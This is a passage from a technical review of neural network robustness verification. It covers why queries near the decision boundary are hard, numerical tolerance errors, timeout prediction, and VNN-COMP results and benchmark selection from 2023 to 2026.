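Ladner and colleagues identify the queries only by number, so we cannot match these times to the number of varying inputs or to the radius. They also do not report how many subproblems each query needed. The last three times are within about 5% of one another, which fits a long fixed computation better than three separate searches, whose lengths would probably vary more. A larger set of varying inputs could lengthen that computation even without splitting, because more neurons would need tight limits.

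### Do such small changes matter in practice?

A proof for a tiny box may have little practical value. Many image files store each colour value as one of 256 levels. If the values run from 0 to 1, neighbouring levels are 1/255, or about 0.004, apart, so a box with a smaller radius around a stored image contains no other image that such a file could store. A proof at that radius is useful only if the network receives values that have not been rounded to these levels.

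The MetaRoom benchmark uses changes with a clearer physical meaning. Its networks classify indoor objects from images of 32 by 56 pixels, and its queries test whether the classification stays the same when the camera moves slightly. Some of these movements are as small as ten micrometres forwards or backwards, or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. Ten micrometres is much less than the width of a human hair, and far less than the normal variation in the position of a moving robot's camera.

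Small boxes can be combined to cover a larger range if only one quantity varies. Each MetaRoom interval runs from −0.00001 to 0.00001 metres, so 500 of them placed end to end cover one centimetre of camera movement. Verifying all 500 would take less than an hour and a half at ten seconds per query. Covering every combination of 500 intervals in each of the six ways a camera can move and turn would take 500^6, or about 1.6 × 10^16, queries.

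MetaRoom's queries are also stricter than the camera movement requires. They give each of the 5,376 colour values its own lower and upper limit, so the box includes many combinations that no camera position would produce. Using the camera movement as the input would reduce the effective input dimension to one, but the verifier would then have to analyse how the image depends on the camera's position.

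Covering a larger box with smaller ones is infeasible when every pixel can change independently. A box of radius 0.02 around an MNIST image needs two boxes of radius 0.01 along each of the 784 coordinates, or 2^784 (about 10^236) in total.

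## Why are queries near the decision boundary hard?

For a fixed network and image, queries are usually easy at small radii, hard just below the critical radius and easy again well above it. The two-neuron network from the first section follows this pattern. Below a radius of 1/3, one linear bound is enough. Between 1/3 and the critical radius of 0.5, the verifier has to split. Above 0.5, a single violating input settles the query.

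The middle stage is the hard band. It begins where the first bound no longer proves robustness, which depends on the verifier, and ends at the critical radius, which depends only on the network and the image. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) measured both ends on an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 30 neurons. Excluding inputs for which it proved nothing, a fast incomplete method proved robustness up to a radius that ranged from 44% to 100% of the critical radius. Each of its checks took less than a second, while a complete check took 11 seconds on average. The band can be much wider on larger networks, where Salman and colleagues found up to a fivefold gap between the radii they could verify and those at which attacks succeeded.

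Well above the critical radius, an attack can usually answer the query by finding a violating input. It moves the input step by step in the direction that lowers the margin fastest, and pulls it back whenever it leaves the box. Suppose the margin is a linear function that depends equally on all 784 pixels of an MNIST image. At a radius 10% above the critical one, violating inputs fill less than 10^−700 of the box, so random sampling would never find one, but an attack can follow the gradient to the worst corner in a single step. On a real network the margin can have several local minima, and just above the critical radius perhaps only one of them is below zero. If the attack ends up in a different minimum, the verifier has to find the violation by splitting.

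### A model of the search

A simple model shows why a small margin can be so expensive. It is an illustration and not a theorem about real verifiers. Suppose that every level of splitting multiplies the relaxation gap by the same factor r, which is less than 1. The verifier can prove the property once the gap is smaller than the true worst-case margin, which takes

log(gap / margin) / log(1/r)

levels, where "gap" is the relaxation gap of the original query. If every subproblem splits in two at each level, the number of final subproblems is 2 to the power of this number. The table gives the results, without rounding up to whole levels.

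| Gap / margin | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1,300 | 3.8 million |
| 100 | 100 | 1.6 million | 1.4 × 10^13 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 5.4 × 10^19 |

For any fixed r, the number of subproblems is a power of gap/margin. The exponent is 1 for r = 0.5, about 3.1 for r = 0.8 and about 6.6 for r = 0.9, so halving the margin multiplies the number of subproblems by 2, 8.6 or 96 respectively. As the perturbation radius approaches its critical value, the margin falls to zero while the gap hardly changes, so the predicted number of subproblems grows without limit.

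Real searches can need far fewer subproblems than the model predicts. In the two-neuron network at a radius of 0.4995, the gap is 0.4995 and the margin is 0.001, a ratio of about 500. With r = 0.5 the model predicts about 500 subproblems, but three are enough, because splitting both neurons removes the gap. In general, a search that splits on neurons never needs more final subproblems than there are on/off patterns, however small the margin. The tree is also rarely full, because the margin is tiny only near the worst input and subproblems elsewhere need fewer splits.

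Searches can also do worse. A split may not improve the worst bound, as happened with the first split in the two-neuron example, so r can be 1 for some levels. Or suppose 50 unstable neurons contribute equally to the gap and each split removes only one neuron's share. A margin of half the gap then takes about 25 levels and 34 million subproblems, while a margin of one hundredth of the gap takes all 50 levels and about 10^15 subproblems.

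The splits may also get worse as the search goes deeper. Bunel and colleagues saw signs of this on the two convolutional MNIST networks they also used to time linear programs. They tested each network at seven closely spaced radii, from 0.11 to 0.14 on the smaller one and from 0.14 to 0.175 on the larger, more robust one. They ran 1,200 queries on the smaller network and 1,000 on the larger, with a limit of one hour per query. Because each network stayed fixed, differences in difficulty among its queries came from the images and the radii.

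On the smaller network, BaBSR was much faster than MIPplanet on easy queries. Its lead shrank as the queries got harder, and MIPplanet was slightly ahead on the hardest. Bunel and colleagues suspect that BaBSR's quick estimate of the best split becomes unreliable after many splits. On the larger network, BaBSR stayed ahead throughout. The linear programs took longer to solve there, so BaBSR had time for at most a tenth as many branches and may never have made enough splits for the estimate to become unreliable. The published plots combine all seven radii, so they do not show how running time changed with the radius.

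### Measurements close to the boundary

PCAMNIST, the set of odd-or-even digit classifiers, is closer to a controlled test because twelve of its queries use the same network and inputs and differ only in the worst-case margin, which is ±1, ±10, ±50, ±100, ±1,000 or ±10,000. A negative margin means that the property is false.

Bunel and colleagues set the margin by changing the allowed difference between the two scores, which moves the true worst-case margin and the first bound by the same amount. The original query's relaxation gap is therefore the same in all twelve cases, and only its ratio to the margin changes. Queries with margins near zero were much harder than the rest, which supports the model's main assumption, but one network is not enough to determine what power of the ratio the amount of computation follows.

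Slightly false properties may be easier to disprove today. Bunel and colleagues' own verifiers looked for violations by evaluating random inputs or the solution of the relaxed problem, which is a weaker search than a gradient attack.

Troxell and colleagues varied the distance to the boundary more directly, on their polynomial networks. They found a point on the decision boundary, centred the box 0.02 away from it, and chose a radius slightly smaller than 0.02. The critical radius is at most 0.02, so the chosen radius can fall only slightly short of it. They ran α,β-CROWN on five queries at each distance, with a 300-second limit.

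| Distance from box to known boundary point | Radius as a share of the critical radius | Timeouts | Average time of finished runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | at least 75% | none | 7.9 s |
| 0.001 | at least 95% | 1 of 5 | 6.6 s |
| 0.0001 | at least 99.5% | 4 of 5 | 7.9 s |

As with the degree of the polynomial, the difficulty appears only in the timeouts. A second comparison, with one query per setting and a limit of 360 seconds, gave similar results. α,β-CROWN took 8 to 10 seconds on comparable queries at a distance of 0.005, took 32 to 35 seconds at 0.002, 0.001, 0.0005 and 0.0002, and timed out at 0.0001. NeuralSAT solved the comparable queries at 0.005 in about 40 seconds and timed out at every smaller distance.

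Under the model, time would increase steadily as the box approaches the boundary. A time that barely changes over a tenfold reduction in distance looks more like an extra fixed-length stage of computation followed by a failed search. With so few queries, the exact position of the jump means little, but the jump suggests that running time far from the boundary poorly predicts running time close to it.

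Queries near the decision boundary are not always slow to solve. Bunel and colleagues also tested 500 queries about whether two vehicles will collide. The queries came from a binary search for the radius at which the network's answer changes, so some lie extremely close to the boundary. Most verifiers solved all of them within about 10 seconds because the network has only 59 hidden neurons, and wrong answers were a greater risk than long solve times.

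### When the margin is as small as the rounding error

Computers store numbers with limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 6 × 10^−8 apart, and each addition can introduce a relative rounding error of about this size. A neuron may add thousands of products, and the total depends slightly on the order of the additions, which varies between machines. If the worst-case margin is smaller than the accumulated error, the property may hold in exact arithmetic but fail on a particular machine, or the reverse.

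At VNN-COMP 2025, the organisers found inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another, as Wu explained in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* (2025). They therefore published two sets of results, one that required violations to be exact and one that allowed a small tolerance. The rankings differed only in the order of fifth and sixth place.

Solvers add their own tolerances. A mixed-integer program usually limits a neuron's output to u·δ, where u is the neuron's upper limit and δ is 0 for "off" and 1 for "on". If the solver accepts δ = 0.00001 as 0 and u is 1,000, a neuron that should be off can still output 0.01, which is enough to turn a small positive margin negative.

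Bunel and colleagues saw false violations of this kind on the vehicle queries. Several versions of their mixed-integer verifier stopped as soon as the solver found an output of zero or less, and some of the inputs they returned did not violate the property. A version that minimised the output and stopped only at a negative value solved every query correctly.

Troxell and colleagues tested this more systematically with exact-radius queries, whose radii range from 0.5 to 0.9999 times the critical radius. In the two-neuron network, radii of 0.999 and 0.9999 times the critical one leave margins of 0.001 and 0.0001. At 0.999, several verifiers reported false violations. Across all 225 queries in the study, Marabou reported five false violations, NeuralSAT two and nnenum one, while α,β-CROWN and PyRAT reported none. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these errors mainly to numerical tolerance.

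The critical radii also have limited precision, because they come from a mixed-integer solver. If the critical radius is 0.02, a query at 0.9999 of it is only 0.000002 below the radius at which it becomes false. A solver with ordinary tolerances could plausibly make an error of that size, so the label "true" is less certain for the closest queries. Rounding probably does not explain the timeouts on the polynomial networks, because Troxell and colleagues discarded any query for which they could find a margin smaller than about 0.001 in size, which is well above ordinary rounding error.

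False violations are fairly easy to catch, since anyone can run the network on the reported input. A false proof is more dangerous because there is no single input to check. Troxell and colleagues found one source of false proofs when they tested radii above the critical radius. A violation exists if any rival class can win, but one routine in a widely used verifier returned only the result for the last rival it checked, so it could declare a property true even after finding that an earlier rival could win. This was a programming error, not a rounding error, and the developers have fixed it.

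A verifier can guard against rounding errors by requiring a minimum margin, for example 0.0001, instead of accepting any positive margin. A proof then remains valid if the total numerical error is below that minimum. But queries whose worst-case margin is close to 0.0001 become the hard ones.

### Predicting a timeout

*Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification* (Kaulen, König and Hoos, 2025) trains classifiers to predict whether a verifier will settle a query before its time limit, so that searches likely to fail can be stopped early to save time.

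Some of the information they use is available before the search starts, including the margin on the original image, the first lower bound on the worst-case margin, the smallest margin an attack found, and the number of unstable neurons. The true worst-case margin lies between the lower bound and the attack's result, and the number of unstable neurons limits the depth of the search. Other information changes during the search, such as the current bounds, the number of subproblems and the share of them already proved. If the lower bound has barely moved after many splits, r is probably close to 1.

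The method pauses the verifier at regular intervals and uses a separate classifier at each pause to predict the chance of a timeout. If that chance is above a chosen threshold, the method stops the run and returns "unknown". A threshold of 0.5 saves the most time. With a threshold of 0.99, the method stops only runs that are predicted to be almost certain to time out, so it abandons fewer queries that the verifier could have solved.

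Kaulen, König and Hoos tested the method with three verifiers, α,β-CROWN, VeriNet and Oval. It cut total running time by 64% on average while solving a similar number of queries. Most of the standard procedure's running time must therefore have gone into runs that produced no answer. However, the classifiers need training examples that the verifier has run up to the full time limit, and the method does not solve any query that the verifier could not already solve.

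### How many queries fall in the hard band?

The answer depends on how the perturbation radius compares with the images' critical radii. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) gives results for three GPU verifiers on ReLU networks at a radius of 0.012, with a limit of one hour per query.

| Networks | Queries | Proved true | Violation found | Undecided by all three |
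|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2,500 | 2,180 | 128 | 192 (7.7%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 102 | 2,262 | 136 (5.4%) |

Most queries were easy in both cases because the radius was below the critical radius of most MNIST images and above that of most CIFAR-10 images. Some undecided queries failed because the software did not support the network, so the search itself failed on fewer than 8% of the MNIST queries and fewer than 6% of the CIFAR-10 queries. These figures combine the successes of three verifiers, and a single verifier leaves more queries undecided.

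The share also varies greatly between networks. In experiments by Kaulen and colleagues on predicting timeouts, α,β-CROWN left 1 of 980 queries undecided on the Conv Small set and used 1.26 GPU hours in total. On another set, named after the verifier Marabou, it left 307 of 500 undecided and used 51.7 GPU hours. Benchmarks that leave out easy queries, such as the CIFAR-100 set from 2025, overstate the share.

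Bosman and colleagues studied critical radii on twelve fully connected MNIST networks with ordinary training. On eleven of them, the critical radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Liu and colleagues had reported that the radii themselves followed a bell curve for most of their networks. Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference between training and test images. They also found that an image with a small critical radius on one network tends to have a small one on others, especially among training images. The same images may therefore often be hard for several networks.

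To estimate roughly how many images are close to the boundary, suppose that critical radii follow a log-normal distribution, that their logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the perturbation radius equals the median critical radius. The critical radius then exceeds the perturbation radius by less than 10% for about 8% of images, and by less than 1% for about 0.8%. Queries at 0.999 of the critical radius would be very rare. But if the first bound proves robustness only up to two-thirds of the critical radius, about 29% of images need at least some splitting. The standard deviation is assumed, not measured, but the calculation shows that looser bounds can make many more queries hard even when the images' distances to the boundary stay the same.

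Measuring a critical radius, by contrast, requires queries near the boundary, because the search converges on it. Liu and colleagues used binary search between 0 and 0.256, with a precision of 0.001. For an image with a critical radius of 0.0227, the first eight queries would be at 0.128, 0.064, 0.032, 0.016, 0.024, 0.020, 0.022 and 0.023. The last is within 2% of the critical radius. At 11 seconds each, these eight queries take about a minute and a half per image on a network with 100 neurons. On a larger convolutional network, they could not get exact radii even after several days of computation.

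Bosman and colleagues reduced the waiting time by testing several radii in parallel. A violation found at 0.02 is also a violation at every larger radius, and a proof at 0.02 also holds at every smaller one, so the search can cancel queries that another result has already answered. Even so, complete verification required too much computation to give dependable results on their convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 and for GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign images.

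### How robust training moves the band

Adversarial training, which trains a network on the violating inputs that attacks find, raises the critical radii. Bosman and colleagues found a significant increase on fully connected networks for all three of their datasets, and verification generally took more computation. At a fixed radius, many images for which an attack could previously find a violating input no longer have one, so the verifier must prove that none exists. Mao and colleagues showed that adversarial training also does little to tighten interval bounds, so the critical radius can increase much more than the radius at which the first bound stops working.

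For example, suppose an ordinary network has a critical radius of 0.02 on some image, and the first bound can prove robustness up to 0.01. A query at 0.05 is then easy, because an attack quickly finds a counterexample. If adversarial training raises the two radii to 0.1 and 0.03, the same query falls between them, in the hard band. Certified training, which also penalises loose bounds, might instead raise them to 0.08 and 0.07, and the first bound would then prove robustness at 0.05.

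These numbers are invented, but the pattern fits Tjeng and colleagues' measurements, in which verifying an adversarially trained network took hundreds of times as many subproblems as verifying a network with the same layout that had certified training. Certified training can still leave many images in the band if the test radius is close to the training radius, because training does little to push the critical radius much beyond the radius it used.

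## What does the verification competition show about scaling since 2020?

VNN-COMP is the best available record of what verifiers can do, because it runs many of them on the same queries under the same rules. Most controlled experiments on scaling test a few networks on one research group's machines. In the two latest editions of VNN-COMP, the winner settled more than 90% of the queries. But the largest network in the competition has stayed the same since 2022, and most of the other very large networks are tested on queries that let only a few inputs vary.

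### Rules, machines and teams

According to VNN-COMP's *International Verification of Neural Networks Competition* website, the competition grew out of a 2019 workshop and held its first edition in 2020. The organisers introduced common file formats and common hardware in 2021, then automatic evaluation and a standard format for violating inputs in 2022. König counts 12 verifiers and 12 benchmarks (sets of related queries) in the 2022 edition. Early scores are hard to compare with later ones because they included a bonus for speed. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* reports that the organisers dropped this bonus and raised the penalty for wrong answers.

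Since then a verifier has earned 10 points for correctly proving a property or finding a violation, nothing for an undecided query, and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers convert each verifier's points on a benchmark to a percentage of the highest total any verifier earned on it, so a benchmark with 12 queries counts as much as one with 1,080.

Each team picks one of three Amazon machines that cost about the same to rent. One has 64 virtual processors and no GPU, and the other two have fewer processors and a GPU with 16 or 24 gigabytes of memory. The options stayed the same from 2023 to 2026, so any progress in those years did not come from newer machines, although some teams switched from processors to GPUs.

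Whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limit for each query, but the limits in one benchmark may total at most six hours. ACAS Xu has 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds each, which adds up to almost exactly six hours. The organisers do not always enforce the cap. In 2026, the limits totalled 15 hours for one benchmark and 11.5 hours for another.

*The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak et al., 2024) describes the first edition with two tracks. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participating teams vote for it, and the extended track if it gets at least one vote.

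| Year | Verifiers ranked | Benchmarks | First, second and third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 | 10 scored, 4 unscored | α,β-CROWN, Marabou, PyRAT |
| 2024 | 8 | 12 regular, 8 extended | α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, Marabou |
| 2025 | 7 | 16 regular, 9 extended | α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT |
| 2026 | 13 | 24 regular, 6 extended | α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT |

The lower places changed a good deal. NeuralSAT came last in 2024 and second a year later.

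### The 2025 results

The 16 regular benchmarks of 2025 covered control systems (ACAS Xu, cersyve and LinearizeNN), images (CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, CORA, MetaRoom, cGAN and Dist Shift), malware detection (MalBeWare), text (safeNLP), aircraft maintenance (Collins RUL), computer systems (NN4Sys) and artificial test problems (SAT ReLU, SoundnessBench and TLL Verify Bench). The nine extended benchmarks were VGGNet16, a vision transformer, YOLO, Traffic Signs, CCTSDB, Collins Aerospace, LSNC-ReLU, ml4acopf and Relusplitter.

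The table gives both sets of regular-track scores from Kaulen and colleagues, one calculated by requiring exact violations and the other by allowing a tolerance of one millionth. The highest possible score was 1,600.

| Verifier | Score, exact | Score, with tolerance | Queries decided, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 | 2,575 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 | 2,437 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 | 2,092 |
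| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | 1,872 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | 1,101 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | 1,596 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | 1,439 |

The individual benchmarks in the regular track add up to 2,699 queries. α,β-CROWN decided 95.4% of them, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 violations. It decided all 1,080 queries from safeNLP, whose networks have 30 inputs and a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. Without safeNLP, the share falls to 92.3%. In the extended track, α,β-CROWN decided 606 of 749 queries, or 80.9%.

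All but one of the 124 undecided queries in the regular track came from three sets of image classifiers: 71 from CIFAR-100, 27 from CORA and 25 from TinyImageNet.

Some answers in the table are not proofs. SobolBox samples a network's inputs, runs an optimiser from the most promising ones, and reports a property as true if the outputs it has computed are consistent with it. On safeNLP it reported 795 of the 1,080 properties as true, although α,β-CROWN found violations for 647. At least 362 of SobolBox's "true" answers must therefore be for queries where α,β-CROWN found a violation. Exact scoring penalised only 21 of SobolBox's answers, while scoring with tolerance penalised 403.

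The same problem occurred with NNV on a much larger network. NNV reported that 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 properties were true and won that benchmark under exact scoring, ahead of α,β-CROWN, which decided 129 queries. α,β-CROWN found 29 violations, so the two verifiers disagreed on at least 19 queries. Under scoring with tolerance, NNV received 19 penalties and fell to last place. For large networks, NNV can use a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain its high count. A year later, it reported only 93 proofs on CIFAR-100 and received no penalties.

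For these reasons α,β-CROWN's results are a better guide to scaling than the best score on each benchmark.

### How much of the record comes from search?

Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN decided 3,164 of the 3,373 regular queries (93.8%) in 2026. Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, decided 3,108. This suggests that the main techniques are now fairly easy to reproduce.

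SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entrant that does not use branch and bound, decided 1,551 queries, or 46%. It runs a gradient attack, then computes CROWN and α-CROWN bounds, and stops without an answer if neither settles the query.

| Answer | α,β-CROWN | SuperSimple | SuperSimple as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation found | 1,182 | 1,007 | 85% |
| Property proved | 1,982 | 544 | 27% |

Most violations are therefore easy to find, but most proofs need more than a first bound. Bounds alone can probably prove somewhat more than the 27%, because SuperSimple produced results on only some of the benchmarks and ran without a GPU. Still, the difference also appears on the smallest networks, those of ACAS Xu, which have 300 neurons and five inputs. SuperSimple found 38 of the 47 violations there but proved only 54 of the 139 true properties, so most of the proofs required splitting or a tighter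 bound.

### Large networks with few varying inputs

The next table compares network size with α,β-CROWN's 2025 results under exact scoring. The time limits are averages calculated from the total time and number of queries in the 2026 edition.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Limit per query | Proved | Violated | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 1,200 s | 17 | 1 | 100% |
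| cGAN | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 1,030 s | 9 | 12 | 100% |
| TLL Verify Bench | 0.02–67 million | 2 | 600 s | 15 | 17 | 100% |
| NN4Sys | 0.03–37 million | 1–308 | 110 s | 194 | 0 | 100% |
| MetaRoom | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 210 s | 94 | 5 | 99% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 100 | 29 | 64.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 137 | 38 | 87.5% |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 3,600 s | 0 | 6 | 100% |
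| Traffic Signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 480 s | 0 | 43 | 95.6% |
| CORA | 0.6 or 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 30 s | 22 | 131 | 85% |
| Vision transformer | about 0.07 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 125 | 0 | 62.5% |
| ACAS Xu | 0.013 million | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 100% |

Parameter count alone would make large networks look easier to verify than small ones. α,β-CROWN decided all 265 queries in the four benchmarks whose largest networks have more than 10 million parameters, but only 582 of 780 (75%) on CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, CORA and the vision transformer, where no network has more than 4 million.

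The number of varying inputs explains much of this reversal. A cGAN network takes a distance and four numbers that describe the surroundings, generates a picture of a vehicle at that distance, and then estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier checks that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. The networks have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, so a verifier can split the input ranges into smaller pieces. The lattice networks in TLL Verify Bench have only two inputs.

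The parameter count of the largest lattice networks, 67 million, is also misleading, because converting these networks for general verifiers left many of their weights at zero.

Three benchmarks break the pattern of large networks with few inputs and smaller ones with many:

- VGGNet16 has both the most parameters and up to 150,528 varying inputs, although some of its queries change only one pixel.
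- Collins Aerospace has 1.2 million varying inputs, but α,β-CROWN found a violation for all six queries and proved nothing. An attack needs gradients and forward passes, not bounds on every neuron, so these results do not show that verifiers can prove properties with a million varying inputs.
- MetaRoom has up to 7.4 million parameters and 5,376 varying inputs, and α,β-CROWN proved 94 of its 100 properties. The camera movements behind those queries are extremely small.

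The published tables are almost certainly wrong to show YOLO, an object detector, as another large network with few inputs. Both the 2025 and the 2026 tables give it 22,000 to 37 million parameters and 1 to 308 varying inputs. The upper parameter count and the whole input range are identical to those of NN4Sys, an unrelated kind of network. The benchmark's description gives an image of 52 by 52 pixels with three colours, or 8,112 inputs, all of which can vary. It also explains that the α,β-CROWN team replaced the main part of the original detector with a much smaller network. YOLO therefore belongs with the image classifiers, and α,β-CROWN's result of 61 decided queries out of 72 is consistent with the results for that group.

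TinyImageNet has a smaller discrepancy. Its description gives images of 64 by 64 pixels, which have 12,288 colour values, but the table lists 9,408. Images of 56 by 56 pixels have 9,408 values, so the network probably receives cropped images.

α,β-CROWN decided a larger share of queries on the TinyImageNet network than on the CIFAR-100 networks, even though the TinyImageNet network has three times as many inputs and about as many parameters. Differences in radius, training and the choice of images can easily outweigh a threefold difference in input dimension.

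The pattern also reflects which benchmarks people choose to submit. A benchmark of 68-million-parameter image classifiers in which every pixel can change might produce only timeouts, so teams would have little reason to vote for it. The table therefore leaves out most combinations of network size and input dimension that researchers considered infeasible.

### Benchmarks that return each year

Benchmarks that appear in several editions give better evidence of progress, because the networks stay the same. ACAS Xu has the longest history. In the comparison by Bunel and colleagues, Reluplex solved 79% of 188 queries with a two-hour limit per query. By 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum each decided all 186 queries within 116 seconds each, and nnenum did so without a GPU. On the first query in the published list, nnenum took 1.4 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 8.5 seconds on a GPU machine, although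 about six of those 8.5 seconds may have been start-up time.

ACAS Xu can no longer show much progress among the best verifiers, but it still shows differences among weaker ones. NNV, for example, decided 110 of the queries in 2025 and 177 in 2026.

The lattice networks allow another comparison over several years. They come from the 240 networks in Ferlez and colleagues' 2021 experiment, where α,β-CROWN settled 64% of the queries within 300 seconds each. In the 2025 competition, it settled all 32 lattice queries, with a limit of about 600 seconds. The competition's selection of networks was probably not easier, since nnenum settled 80% of the original 240 but only 56% of the competition's 32. The longer limit, different hardware and better software may all have contributed to α,β-CROWN's improvement.

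The CIFAR-100 benchmark is more informative about current limits. Its two networks are ResNets, image classifiers with shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the next few layers. They have 17 and 19 convolutional layers, and the larger is almost a standard ResNet-18. The 2022 version used four networks, so its results are not directly comparable. The next table gives the number of queries decided in 2025 and 2026.

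| Benchmark | Queries | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 186, then 186 | 186, then 183 | 185, then 186 |
| Collins RUL | 62 | 62, then 62 | 62, then 62 | 62, then 62 |
| CORA | 180 | 153, then 152 | 152, then 151 | 148, then 150 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 129, then 160 | 112, then 137 | 86, then 119 |

On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN's share rose from 64.5% to 80% in one year, with the same limit and the same type of machine. If the images stayed the same, this would be strong evidence of better software.

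The queries may have differed between the two years, because proposers supply a program that draws them at random. A benchmark can therefore keep its networks and still change its images. On Collins RUL, where verifiers decided every query in both years, the number of true properties rose from 39 to 45, so the set of queries must have changed. On CIFAR-100, all three verifiers improved by similar amounts and also found more violations, as they would on an easier sample.

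NeuralSAT might serve as a control, because the two competition reports list the same version of its code. If the listed version is correct, NeuralSAT's gain of 25 queries came from the sample or the machine, and most of α,β-CROWN's gain of 31 may have the same cause. But the listing could be out of date. NeuralSAT's measured start-up time fell from 5.9 to 3.2 seconds, which suggests that something had changed. PyRAT can't serve as a control, because it moved from a machine without a GPU to one with a GPU.

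This uncertainty affects the overall trend. Twenty-two of the benchmarks in the 2026 regular track also appeared in either track in 2025, if we leave out Relusplitter because it shrank from 220 queries to 120. On those 22, the share of queries that α,β-CROWN decided rose from 93.2% to 94.1%, and its undecided queries fell from 218 to 187. CIFAR-100 accounts for the entire drop of 31, since gains and losses on the other 21 benchmarks cancelled out.

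On the CORA benchmark, by contrast, the leading verifiers showed no progress, leaving about 30 of the 180 queries undecided in both years. Its networks have seven hidden layers of 250 neurons and were trained either in the ordinary way or with one of two methods meant to make verification easier. The time limit is 30 seconds.

### How selection changes the solved share

The choice of queries can change the share solved more than several years of progress can. Konstantin Kaulen's benchmark Challenging Certified Training, new in 2026, shows this especially clearly because he first tested all the candidate queries. The timeout rates for certified training given earlier come from those tests. α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 queries (5%) across all six networks.

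Kaulen chose ten queries per network for the competition. Two had previously taken less than 10 seconds, two 10 to 100 seconds, and three 100 to 1,000 seconds, while three had timed out. α,β-CROWN failed on 22 of these 60 queries (37%), with an average time limit of six minutes. The networks and the verifier were essentially the same as before. The failure rate rose sevenfold mainly because of how Kaulen picked the queries, and partly because of the shorter time limit.

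Other benchmarks use cruder filters. The CIFAR-100 benchmark leaves out images that plain CROWN could verify, and the α,β-CROWN team filtered TinyImageNet in much the same way. Violations make up about 18% of the CIFAR-100 set. For the vision transformer benchmark, the team removed both the images that a CROWN-like method could verify and those for which a strong attack found a violation. A solved share of 62.5% on that set therefore describes only queries that neither the method nor the attack could settle. The ml4acopf benchmark, which concerns electrical power networks, uses queries that were adjusted until a simple attack no longer succeeded.

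Filtering also makes benchmarks harder to compare. Suppose plain CROWN can verify 80% of the images for one network and 20% for another, and a complete verifier then decides 65% of the remaining images for each. The published share is 65% for both, but over all images the verifier decides 93% for the first network and 72% for the second.

Voting has the opposite effect, because teams have an incentive to choose benchmarks that their verifiers can read and solve. This may partly explain why α,β-CROWN decided 95.4% of the regular queries in 2025 but 80.9% of the extended ones. Seven of the nine extended benchmarks moved to the regular track in 2026, which made that track harder, so the drop in the share decided from 95.4% to 93.8% does not by itself show that verification got worse.

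Many teams that propose benchmarks also compete. In 2025, the α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 25 benchmarks, and the nnenum, CORA and NeuralSAT teams proposed others. α,β-CROWN decided 82% of the queries in its team's seven benchmarks and 97% in the other eighteen, so its team's benchmarks did not inflate its solved share. The lower figure is presumably because the team had filtered out many easy queries. α,β-CROWN may still have had an advantage over its rivals, because its team knew the networks well and the CIFAR-100 networks came from training that used CROWN bounds, on which α,β-CROWN relies.

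Teams can also tune their programs to the benchmarks, because they know the networks and the kind of property in advance, although they must fix their settings before the organisers draw the final queries. NNV's developers choose a different procedure for each benchmark, while NeuralSAT's developers use the same settings throughout. A better result in a later year may reflect another year of adjusting a verifier to familiar networks, and may not carry over to new ones.

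The six-hour cap limits what these results can show about scaling. If a benchmark has 200 queries, each can run for at most 108 seconds on average. Searches that exceed their time limit count as undecided, so the competition cannot measure how quickly the running time of hard queries grows. Longer limits would be expensive. A single verifier that used all its time in 2026 would have run for 147.5 hours, and the organisers already describe the cost of renting machines as high. Their ideas for future editions include less tuning and benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year.

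### An independent comparison

König tested verifiers as an ordinary user would, with default settings and on networks their developers had not prepared for. The study used 79 image classifiers from published work, 41 trained on MNIST and 38 on CIFAR-10, with 100 images for each. König ran five verifiers on CPUs and three on GPUs, using about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time. The table below adds results for the CPU verifiers to the GPU totals given earlier for ReLU networks at a radius of 0.012, and shows how many queries every verifier in a group solved.

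| Networks | Verifiers | Queries | Solved by at least one | Solved by all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | five on processors | 2,500 | 1,913 | 42 |
| MNIST | three on GPUs | 2,500 | 2,308 | 948 |
| CIFAR-10 | five on processors | 2,500 | 972 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | three on GPUs | 2,500 | 2,364 | 1,048 |

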